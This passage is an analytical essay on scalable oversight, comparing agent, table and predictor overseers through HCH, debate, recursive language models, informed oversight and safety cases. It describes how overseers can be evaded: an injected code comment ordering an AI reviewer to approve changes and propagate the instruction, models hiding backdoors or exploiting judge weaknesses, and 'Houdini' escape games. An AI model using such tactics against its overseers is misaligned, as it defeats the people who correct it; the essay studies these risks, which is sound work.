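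Dai, though sceptical of HCH himself, made a similar point about interests. On his reading of economics, most of the waste in organisations comes from people wanting different things, and he asked why copies with the same aims and unlimited free labour would still fail. Wentworth answered that people often can't tell which piece of work helped and which did harm, even if they agree about everything else. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who got on well and still had many such problems. Another commenter described a shared house during the pandemic that replaced hours of negotiation with a charge for each unit of infection risk. The housemates all trusted each other, but the charge still helped because it showed each person what their choices cost the others.

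Rohin Shah replied that he had expected the relay to go badly. Before anyone played, he guessed that one of the harder problems would need about 1,500 players and take more than 50 times as long as he would take alone. He thought AI groups would be different because developers can spend a very long time designing one good procedure and then give it to every copy of the model, whereas a company has to train each employee separately. Wentworth found this persuasive but thought that if so much depended on the procedure, people should be testing it on humans now.

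Shah's argument seems to be the best reason not to treat the relay as decisive. It applies most strongly to an overseer reduced to a table, where nearly all the thinking goes into the procedure. But it explains only why a good procedure would be easy to share. Somebody still has to find one, which the relay players couldn't do in ten minutes.

### Language models that work in pieces

If people supply a good procedure, models can follow it for a very long time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and 20 take 1,048,575. A model that makes one mistake per hundred moves would complete the ten-disk puzzle without an error about three times in 100,000 attempts.

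The system gave each move to a separate agent, discarded replies that showed signs of trouble, and had agents vote on each move until one option was k votes ahead. It finished more than a million moves without an error.

The arithmetic of the voting explains why this is possible. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong move. For any sequence of votes that ends with the right move k ahead, there is a mirror image that ends with the wrong move k ahead. The first is (p / (1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second, so

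chance of choosing the wrong move = 1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))ᵏ)

With p at 99%, the 20-disk puzzle would go like this:

| Lead needed, k | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of finishing without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

The formula holds only if the votes are independent. Independence is easier to arrange here than in oversight, because nobody is trying to trick the agents and a simple program can compare two moves.

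The puzzle also requires very little understanding. In the usual solution for 20 disks, every odd-numbered move takes the smallest disk one peg further in a fixed direction, and every even-numbered move is the only legal one that leaves the smallest disk alone. An overseer would need to know only whether the move is odd or even, which peg has the smallest disk, and which of the other two pegs has the smaller disk on top. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 situations, so a table with 12 entries could determine every move. The experiment is good evidence that long chains of tiny steps can be reliable, but it doesn't show whether a harder task can be broken into tiny steps.

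*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a method that comes closer to finding the steps itself. It keeps a long text outside the model, in a programming environment. The model writes code to look at parts of the text, decides how to divide up the question, and calls itself on the pieces, much as Ought's workers would open a pointer. The method handled texts more than ten times longer than the model could read directly. Across four kinds of long-text task, GPT-5 used this way scored a median of 26% higher than a method that summarises as it goes, and 13% higher than the coding tool Claude Code, at a similar cost.

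This is an advance on the 2018 puzzles, because nobody gave the model a way to split each question. But it is much weaker evidence for a narrow overseer, because a snippet can be far longer than ten words and nothing stops the model from reading a passage that an attacker wrote. The splitting is also usually shallow, whereas Christiano's trees would need many levels. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the main experiments with the open models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, reports that the original method allowed only one level of calls by default, so the assistants couldn't call assistants of their own. In the repeated experiments, models made redundant calls, lost the required format and took far longer, apparently when they were allowed deeper recursion.

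Two other papers from 2026 make the narrow view part of the model's design. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, a model can pause its reasoning to hand a subproblem to a fresh copy of itself. As in HCH, the answer is undefined if the calls never end, and the experiments limit the number of rounds. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* calls the text for the current subproblem the *active frame*. The running copy sees only that frame and returns only its answer to the copy that called it. This is close to the arrangement that Saunders and Dai were arguing about, but the frame is there to help the model reason, and nobody has limited it to a set of inputs that people could check.

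### What a judge has to do in a debate

A group that splits up a question has to check every part, because it doesn't know where the answer depends on a doubtful fact. In a debate, the judge might only have to read one line. If one debater would lose unless the judge rejected the water company's claim, that debater would have a strong reason to find the footnote about East Hill and show it to the judge.

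Christiano tried a version of this with pictures, using a game in which two people argue about an image the judge can't see. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* quotes his description of three rounds. One player says the image shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then supports the claim about the ears by describing two lines that meet at 60 degrees, and so on down to a single pixel. The judge may look at a pixel only if the players disagree about it. Christiano thought the honest player could win quite easily, and that a group using amplification could follow the same steps in reverse, starting from pixels, to recognise a cat.

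Irving and colleagues played a similar game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie. In their example, the honest player says that a small area is the cat's green eye, and the liar says it is a blade of grass. The honest player answers that if it were grass, there would be some green at the top or bottom of the area. Eventually the liar has to deny something that one pixel can prove.

Checking the pixel is easy, but the judge must also recognize that grass would continue beyond the area and an eye wouldn't, which takes a fair amount of ordinary knowledge. The judge also hears the whole conversation, so only the view of the picture is narrow. Three rounds and some informal games among people who understood the idea don't amount to a measurement.

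In theory, debate could let such a judge settle a question without being able to work out the answer. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. The judge can't count them. Her opponent, Bob, asks her to split the total between the two halves of the range, and she says 95 up to 500 and 74 above. Bob knows that the second figure should be 73, so he asks her to split that one. After about ten rounds, Alice's false claim is about a single number, which the judge can check. For primes up to a billion billion, the debate would take about 60 rounds. The judge does some addition and tests one number, and Alice can win only by giving the true count at the start.

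Irving and his co-authors prove a general version. With a suitable judge that works in *polynomial time*, meaning its work grows only moderately with the length of the question, perfect debaters can settle any problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. A judge who just checks a proposed answer can settle only problems in the class NP, which most computer scientists believe is much smaller.

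The theorem assumes the judge never makes a mistake and both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power. It also assumes the debaters can't lie about whatever the judge finally inspects. For debates with real people, the paper instead relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which it describes as something to test.

Assuming unlimited computing power is awkward, since an honest Alice has to count all the primes up to a billion billion. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras later designed *doubly-efficient debate*, in which the honest debater's work also stays polynomial, even against a dishonest opponent that may do exponentially more work. The result applies to tasks that somebody could write out as a long computation whose individual steps a person can judge. It therefore assumes much of what Dai doubted, although no person has to carry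 out all the steps.

A dishonest debater can also make an argument whose flaw nobody can find. The argument might reach a false conclusion through 1,000 plausible steps, with a mistake somewhere among them. The honest debater may be sure the conclusion is wrong without knowing which step to attack. In 2025 the same three researchers proposed *prover-estimator debate*, in which one AI, the prover, breaks up the claim, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is right. If the estimator gives each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9% chance of being right, and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37%, so the argument fails without anyone finding the mistake.

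An honest debater is guaranteed to be able to win with about as much computing power as its opponent, but only under an assumption of *stability*. Roughly, true claims must have supporting arguments that still hold when the probabilities of their parts change slightly. A correct argument with 1,000 indispensable steps could fail in the same way as the flawed one. The assumption might exclude a lot of mathematics, but probably fewer everyday judgments, where several pieces of evidence usually support the same conclusion.

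Even a judge that is nearly a tool leaves agents in the system. Each debater chooses what to say in order to win, so the behavioural definition fits the debaters. The digit game showed this on a small scale. The judge was a fixed network, and the players searched through thousands of games against it for each move. The liar's search found the judge's weakness for 8s and 9s without anyone pointing it out. A safety argument for debate therefore needs two agents that keep each other honest, and both could find a bad entry in the judge's table.

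### Debates with human judges

The theorems don't establish whether people are good enough judges, and experiments have had conflicting results. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) built on an earlier study in which people could only skim a passage but read one argument for each of two answers. The arguments didn't make them more accurate, and neither did the round of counter-arguments added in the 2022 study.

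*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion with a freer format, in which judges could reply to the debaters between turns and debaters could quote evidence from the text. It is hard to say which difference mattered, but a judge who can ask questions isn't limited to what others choose to show her. This makes the positive result less useful for the low-bandwidth case, since an overseer's table can't include a reply to every possible conversation. OpenAI's earlier debates between people, on physics questions with counterintuitive answers, used a stricter recursive structure to save the judge work, but they were small and didn't use quoted evidence.

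### Which tasks survive a narrow view

A narrow view has clearly been enough for tasks with a known method, where each step makes sense without the others and the overseer can trust the facts it looks up. The 2018 puzzles and the Towers of Hanoi were tasks of this kind, and none of them needed tacit knowledge. Recognising digits perhaps does, since few people could write down what makes a 4 different from a 9. But the judge in the digit debate had learned the difference from thousands of examples beforehand, and the debaters, who saw the whole image, chose what to show it.

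Results get worse when people have to find the split themselves or when the meaning depends on the rest of the text. The film reviews are the closest of these experiments to Dai's translation example, because a judge who saw one quotation couldn't tell that "kids" was an insult. Recursive language models split long texts themselves, and their success is a reason to doubt that the poor results with people will carry over to AI. But a model that chooses its own snippets, at any length, can see much more than a low-bandwidth overseer. No experiment here shows that a task like reading a review can still be done when every participant sees about ten words.

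These studies also didn't test whether helpfulness or corrigibility survives when tasks are split. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* says a way of splitting tasks has to be both capable and corrigible, but the experiments measured only capability. The puzzles had no user whose wishes a group could misread. A system could finish a million moves without an error and still split a manager's request into guessing her values and searching for whatever best satisfies them.

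Researchers could test this with today's models. They might write 200 requests to the water company's assistant, half of them with a consequence that the manager would want to approve first. In the request about East Hill, for example, one email might say that the station costs too much, and another, sent weeks earlier, that a hospital depends on it. One group of models would see everything, and another would see ten words at a time. The researchers would count how often each group asked the manager before acting. In the other 100 requests, asking would waste her time. Without those requests, a table that always returns "ask the manager" would get a perfect score.

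## What a safety argument has to show for each kind of overseer

Developers who train a system by amplification will have to argue that it is safe to use, and what they have to show depends on the overseer they choose. The safety claim is fairly narrow. As Saunders explains in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Christiano wants an AI that tries to do what its overseer would want and is about as capable as one that developers could build by some known but unsafe method. He doesn't promise that it will never take a catastrophic action, that it will never misunderstand its user, or that it can safely design its successors.

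An argument for even this much needs quite different premises for an agent, a checked table and a goal-free predictor such as LawZero's:

| What the argument must establish | Agent | Checked table | Goal-free predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims | It wants to help the people it works for | Whoever filled it in hid no purpose in the entries | No goal arose during training |
| Inputs | Nothing it meets can change its aims | Checkers covered every input, and nothing larger gets through | Its estimates hold up on inputs that somebody chose to mislead it |
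| Ability | It understands the task well enough to notice harm | Many small lookups add up to enough competence | Its estimates are accurate and calibrated, even for rare harms |
| The whole system | A group of helpful agents stays helpful | Safe entries combine safely | The surrounding code asks about the right harms and acts on the answers |

*Calibrated* here means that when the predictor gives many events a 1% chance, about 1% of them happen.

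### One change to a payment system

Suppose a company's payment software gives up when a bank is slow to answer. An AI writes a change that makes the software try again after ten seconds and gives each attempt its own reference number so that staff can trace it. Both parts sound sensible, but together they can make a customer pay twice. The bank recognises a repeated payment by its reference number, so if the first attempt was only slow, the bank will treat the second as a new payment. An overseer has to approve or reject the change, and its decision will help train the next model.

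An experienced engineer who read the whole change might well notice the problem, since she would already know that customers hate paying twice. But the AI could have left a comment in the code stating that the bank discards duplicates, which is true only of duplicates with the same number, and she might believe it and make an ordinary mistake. If the overseer were an AI agent, the comment could instead contain an instruction to approve this change and all later ones, and to copy the instruction into its review notes. An overseer that obeyed would no longer be working for the company, and the next overseer to read the notes might obey it too.

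A table is much harder to attack in this way, because no lookup contains more than a few words. But it can still miss a fault that involves more than one entry. Suppose the table returns "yes" when asked whether the software should try again if a bank doesn't answer, and "yes" when asked whether each attempt should have its own reference number. The people who checked those entries were right to accept them, but together they cause a fault. The review catches it only if its designers included a step that compares retries with reference numbers. They could add that step after the first complaint, but a program with 1,000 features has 499,500 pairs of features that might interact.

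A predictor could read the whole change and treat the comment as something the AI wrote, not as an instruction. Suppose it estimates a 0.3% chance of double charges, which is below the company's 1% limit. Its estimates may be well calibrated for ordinary changes but badly wrong for this one if the AI has learned which changes get low scores. If the predictor wrongly passes one dangerous change in 100, an AI that tried 300 dangerous changes would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. The company also has to ask about the right harm, because an estimate of the chance of double charges doesn't cover whether the new tracing records expose card numbers.

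### Which premises people can test

Ability is the easiest to test. The company could plant 200 known faults in old changes, mix the faulty changes with sound ones, and count how many faults each overseer catches and how many sound changes it blocks. This test works equally well for all three overseers, and it would soon show whether a table can do the job.

People could check every entry in a table, so coverage of its inputs is the only premise in the comparison that they could settle completely. They can't check an agent's response to every possible input. If testers show an agent 3,000 hostile comments and it resists them all, they can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 comments of that kind. But they learn very little about kinds of comments that none of them thought of.

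Testers can check a predictor's calibration wherever they eventually learn the outcome. For common faults, this might take a few months. For a harm with an estimated chance of one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 changes with that score to expect three cases, and it would be reckless to collect the data by letting the harm happen. It is even harder to test whether the predictor has goals, because a predictor with a goal might behave well whenever it suspected a test.

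Checking a table's entries one at a time cannot establish that they combine safely. People would have to test whole reviews or prove something about the procedure that combines the lookups. Replacing an agent with a table therefore makes the safety argument depend on a premise about a procedure instead of one about a mind. That is probably good for safety, because a procedure doesn't change while people study it.

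### Knowing what the model knows

One requirement for every kind of overseer is *informed oversight*, which means knowing enough about how a model produced its output to reward it correctly. In the formal version in Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an agent A produces an output y, and an overseer B gives it a reward, B(y). B wants A to maximise U(y), the output's real value to B, as well as it can. This works if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, which means roughly that A can't predict B's errors. If A can predict them, it gets more reward by exploiting them than by doing good work.

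The difficulty remains even if the overseer is smarter than the agent. Suppose the payment software needs a random number generator to produce security codes. Some generators rely on constants that can be chosen so that whoever chose them can predict every later code. Even a much cleverer reviewer may be unable to tell from the constants alone whether this was done, so she needs to know how the model chose them.

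Christiano's plan is to train the model to explain its choices in as much detail as the overseer requests. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* says that nothing guarantees the explanations will match the model's actual reasoning. It argues that honesty is probably the easiest way to earn reward, because a false explanation has to survive thorough checks, much as a company's false accounts have to add up for an auditor. That seems reasonable for a long calculation but is less convincing for the constants, because "I picked them at random" is a short lie with no details to check for consistency.

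The overseer has to understand what the model knows, but it doesn't have to understand everything the model does. Christiano's example is linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight line to data. He thinks it probably knows nothing that its user doesn't, even though running it is much easier than working out the line by hand. The constants are a harder case because the model would know something about them that the reviewer doesn't.

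### Ascription universality

Christiano tried to define this kind of knowledge with *ascription universality*. An overseer has this property if it is better informed than any computation it may have to oversee, up to some size limit. This means that, for every reasonable way of describing what the computation believes, we should trust the overseer's beliefs over the computation's.

It would be too much to require the overseer to be more accurate about everything, because even a foolish computation sometimes guesses right. Christiano's condition is about trust instead. For any quantity X, and any information we might get about the two sets of beliefs,

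our estimate of X, given that information = our expectation of the overseer's estimate of X, given that information

Suppose the overseer gives the payment change a 2% chance of causing double charges, while the best account of the model's reasoning is that it expects them with 60% probability. If we learned both figures and still settled on 2%, the overseer would pass in this case. If the 60% worried us, it would be because we thought the model might know something the overseer had missed.

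The definition depends on who "we" are, which is a problem for a reduced overseer. Christiano accepts that limiting what a person sees removes know-how she can use only on larger inputs. A group of such people can't be universal from the point of view of somebody who has that know-how. He suggests judging the group from a less informed point of view, and compares this to learning that somebody who knew little chemistry would expect an AI to be safe. The AI might still cause an obvious chemical accident, but he thinks we should be fairly happy overall. A critic replied that we would normally have no reason to trust a less informed view over our own. The payment change example supports the critic, because somebody who didn't know how banks use reference numbers would approve the change.

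Christiano doesn't expect a group of people to be universal even if they can read anything, because some complicated inputs would probably make them behave badly. He wants a set of inputs small enough for people to behave sensibly on all of them but rich enough for the group to understand everything it oversees. Nobody has shown that such a set exists. A predictor might come closer, since it can read widely without following instructions in the text. But it would still need all the information the model has learned, including any weaknesses the model has found in the predictor.

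Considering only the finished product's beliefs may also not be enough. *Nuances with ascription universality* suggests that a definition should ascribe to a system the beliefs of any system that helped create it. This would cover the constants, which have no knowledge of their own, and a table that an AI filled in for its own purposes. In a reply to the post, Christiano expected the right definition to work for both informed oversight and making HCH secure, but that is a hope about future work.

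### Christiano's two guarantees

Christiano wants guarantees that the trained model will perform well on average and that it will never act with malice, even in the worst case. A model that charges customers twice because it didn't know about reference numbers has made a benign mistake, which counts against the first guarantee. A model that understood the fault and hid it would violate the second.

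An agent probably helps most with average performance, because it can recognise good work that nobody described in advance. But a good average can be misleading for software. One critic pointed out that a single wrong character can stop a program from running, so the sum of separate scores for each decision may be a poor measure of the program's value. An overseer who gave each half of the payment change ten out of ten would have this problem. Christiano replied that an overseer can allow for it, for example by penalising the first mistake more heavily. To do so, the overseer has to understand how the decisions fit together, which is easier for an agent than for a table.

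The average also covers only the cases in the training sequence. Christiano accepts that a model that stops learning at deployment could perform arbitrarily badly afterward. Developers can correct ordinary failures with new data, but a correction made after a catastrophe would come too late.

For the guarantee against malice, Christiano describes three approaches:

- *Adversarial training* searches for inputs that make the model turn against its users, then trains it on them.
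- *Verification* tries to prove that no such input exists.
- *Transparency* means looking inside the model for reasoning that could lead to malicious behaviour.

He illustrates the limits of searching for failures by supposing that finding the Nth one takes 2ᴺ seconds. The 20th would then take 12 days and the 30th 34 years, but a widely used model might run into the 30th by chance.

A table helps most with verification. A proof needs a specification of acceptable behaviour, and nobody can write one for a whole person. Christiano suggested using a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the specification, and either restricting the first round to a small range of questions or starting from an explicit core of reasoning. Later rounds could build on the first. A critic doubted that this would be practical, because most verification methods need fast, unlimited access to the specification, and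 an amplified overseer is slow and expensive to run.

A predictor could help with both guarantees. It can estimate the average harm from a kind of change, and it can act as a guard that blocks some disastrous outputs. But a guard doesn't remove malice from the model whose outputs it checks.

None of this ensures that the trained model learns what the overseer teaches. Hubinger therefore judges proposals separately on outer alignment, which is roughly whether people should want the training objective, and inner alignment, which is whether the trained model pursues it. The choice of overseer mainly affects outer alignment. A commenter on *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* made much the same distinction. The commenter was optimistic about IDA as a way to define a target, but found the problem of hitting it "super-worrying" for IDA and probably for any approach based on machine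 learning.

Christiano argues that inspectors could find at least the malicious failures. A model becomes intelligent only by doing well on its training data, so any part that can plan a clever betrayal must already be doing something on that data. Inspectors could look for it there, before the conditions for betrayal arise. But if developers keep training away whatever the inspectors find, the only failures left may be ones inspectors can't see. Christiano advises treating a single discovery as a near miss and seriously rethinking the project, unless developers have great confidence in their methods.

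### Measuring overseers as players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on the chance that a weaker AI can oversee a stronger one. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard and a Houdini, an AI that tries to defeat the oversight. Each model gets an Elo rating, the kind that chess players have, for its skill in each role:

chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

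A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in 11. The researchers related these ratings to each model's general Elo on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model can play at all, rise in a straight line, and level off once it plays perfectly. A simple game of counting to 21 roughly followed this pattern.

They also analysed a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The chain works only if every step succeeds, so they multiply the steps' chances of success. Suppose skill at the game rises one point for each point of general ability, and the final Houdini is 1,000 points above the first Guard in general ability but only 200 points better at this game. A single Guard would succeed 24% of the time, and a chain of six would succeed 86% of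 the time. If the game favours the Houdini when the two models are equally capable, a single step works best.

They estimated how often oversight would succeed with the best number of steps if the final Houdini were 400 general Elo points above the first Guard:

| Game | What the Houdini does | What the Guard does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Argues an assigned side of a question | Judges the debate after three rounds | 51.7% |
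| Mafia | Hides among five villagers and eliminates them | Works with other villagers to identify it | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Adds a hidden fault to a program that still passes its tests | Inspects the program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Plays an AI trying to escape from a company | Plays the company's monitor | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so the debate figure is much weaker than it looks. The rates also come from fitted lines that Engels and colleagues assume never level off. In the backdoor games actually played, even the strongest Houdinis won only about half the time against the weakest Guards, so the 10% figure presumably describes attackers stronger than any in the experiment. Stronger Houdinis won more often mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker Houdinis.

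Backdoor Code is the closest of the four games to the payment change. But the experimenters removed all comments from the code, so no Guard had to resist a false claim about the bank or an instruction to approve the change.

More important for the choice of overseer, the analysis assumes that every Guard sides with the people it works for. The experimenters told the models which role to play, and the analysis treats each model in the chain as trustworthy once the Guard below it wins. The ratings measure how well an overseer plays but not whose side it is on. If each of the six Guards had a 5% chance of siding with the model it was overseeing, independently of the others, the 86% would fall to 63%. If they all learned the same bad aim, adding more Guards might not help at all.

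A fixed table can't switch to helping the attackers, but it also doesn't improve as AI systems become more capable in general. Its rating would stay flat while the attackers' ratings rose, unless people found better ways to combine its lookups.

Engels and colleagues say that their games are simple and that failures in a real chain may depend on each other. They also point out that the risk recurs each time developers repeat the process. If each round carried a 10% chance of permanently losing control, the probability of still being in control would fall below half after seven rounds.

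### What a safety case assumes about the judge

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 researchers at the UK AI Security Institute sketched one for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The company would use debate to train the AI to be honest. The case rests on four claims: the AI has become good at the debate game, doing well in the game means it is mostly honest, it won't become much less honest in use, and its work can tolerate some errors.

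The step from winning debates to being honest depends most on the overseer. It holds only if the judge reliably rewards the honest side, which requires either a judge who wants the truth and is hard to mislead or a fixed judging procedure with the same effect. If a judge always believed that banks discard duplicates, an AI could become excellent at debate by exploiting that mistake. According to the sketch, its argument would become convincing if researchers solved several open problems. It doesn't claim that any present system meets the four conditions.

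The claim about continued honesty addresses Christiano's concern about models that stop learning, because training would continue while the AI was in use. The claim about tolerating errors allows the AI to be only mostly honest. This may suit research, where other people can often repeat an experiment before anyone relies on it. It suits payment software less well, since one bad change could wrongly charge thousands of customers within an hour. Whichever overseer it used, the company could make its safety argument easier by trying each change on 1% of customers first and keeping a quick way to undo it.

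### Mixed designs

Since each overseer has a different weak point, developers might do better to combine them. The simplest way is to require approval from both an agent and a predictor. If each misses 5% of dangerous changes and their mistakes are independent, only 0.25% get past both, but 5% still do if both miss the same changes because they share a false belief about banks. Requiring both approvals can also block more good changes. If each overseer blocks 10% of them, together they could block up to 20%, and engineers will start looking for ways around the overseers.

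A more promising design would let an agent read but not decide. It would read the whole payment change and answer 20 fixed yes-or-no questions, such as whether the software retries a payment and whether each attempt gets a new number. A table would then give the decision for each set of answers. For example, "yes" to both of those questions would send the change to an engineer. There are about a million possible sets of answers. At the rate Christiano assumed for testers, one person could check them all in about five years, and a small team could do it in one. A hostile comment could still make the agent lie, but the agent couldn't pass a persuasive paragraph on to whoever decides. The design keeps some of the agent's understanding, but it misses any danger that none of the 20 questions covers.

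*Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes another compromise for the start of the process. Developers would begin with a system that knows a great deal, as if it had learned everything on Wikipedia, but would limit how long it can think about each answer. It should then be too weak to do anything dangerous that its overseer couldn't recognise. This helps with the first rounds, but amplification is meant to overcome that kind of limit, so the safety argument has to change as the system improves.

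Saunders's stopgap, a high-bandwidth overseer used only for limited tasks and a limited time, is also a compromise. The payment company might let an agent review changes to its refund pages for six months but keep it away from the code that moves money between banks. Such limits reduce the damage from a chance failure. They protect less against someone who has already prepared an attack, who may need only one review to succeed.

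Without a way to predict when the system will fail, developers would be guessing where to set the limit. They would also be under pressure to extend it, since six months without an incident looks like evidence of safety even if nobody tried an attack during that time. Still, this seems the most practical of the mixed designs, because developers could use it before anyone finds a universal core or proves that a predictor has no goals. Saunders adds that the work would be useful whether or not it succeeds. If overseers who see a lot can do a task safely, people may be able to break each of their steps down further. If they can't, overseers who see very little won't be able to either.
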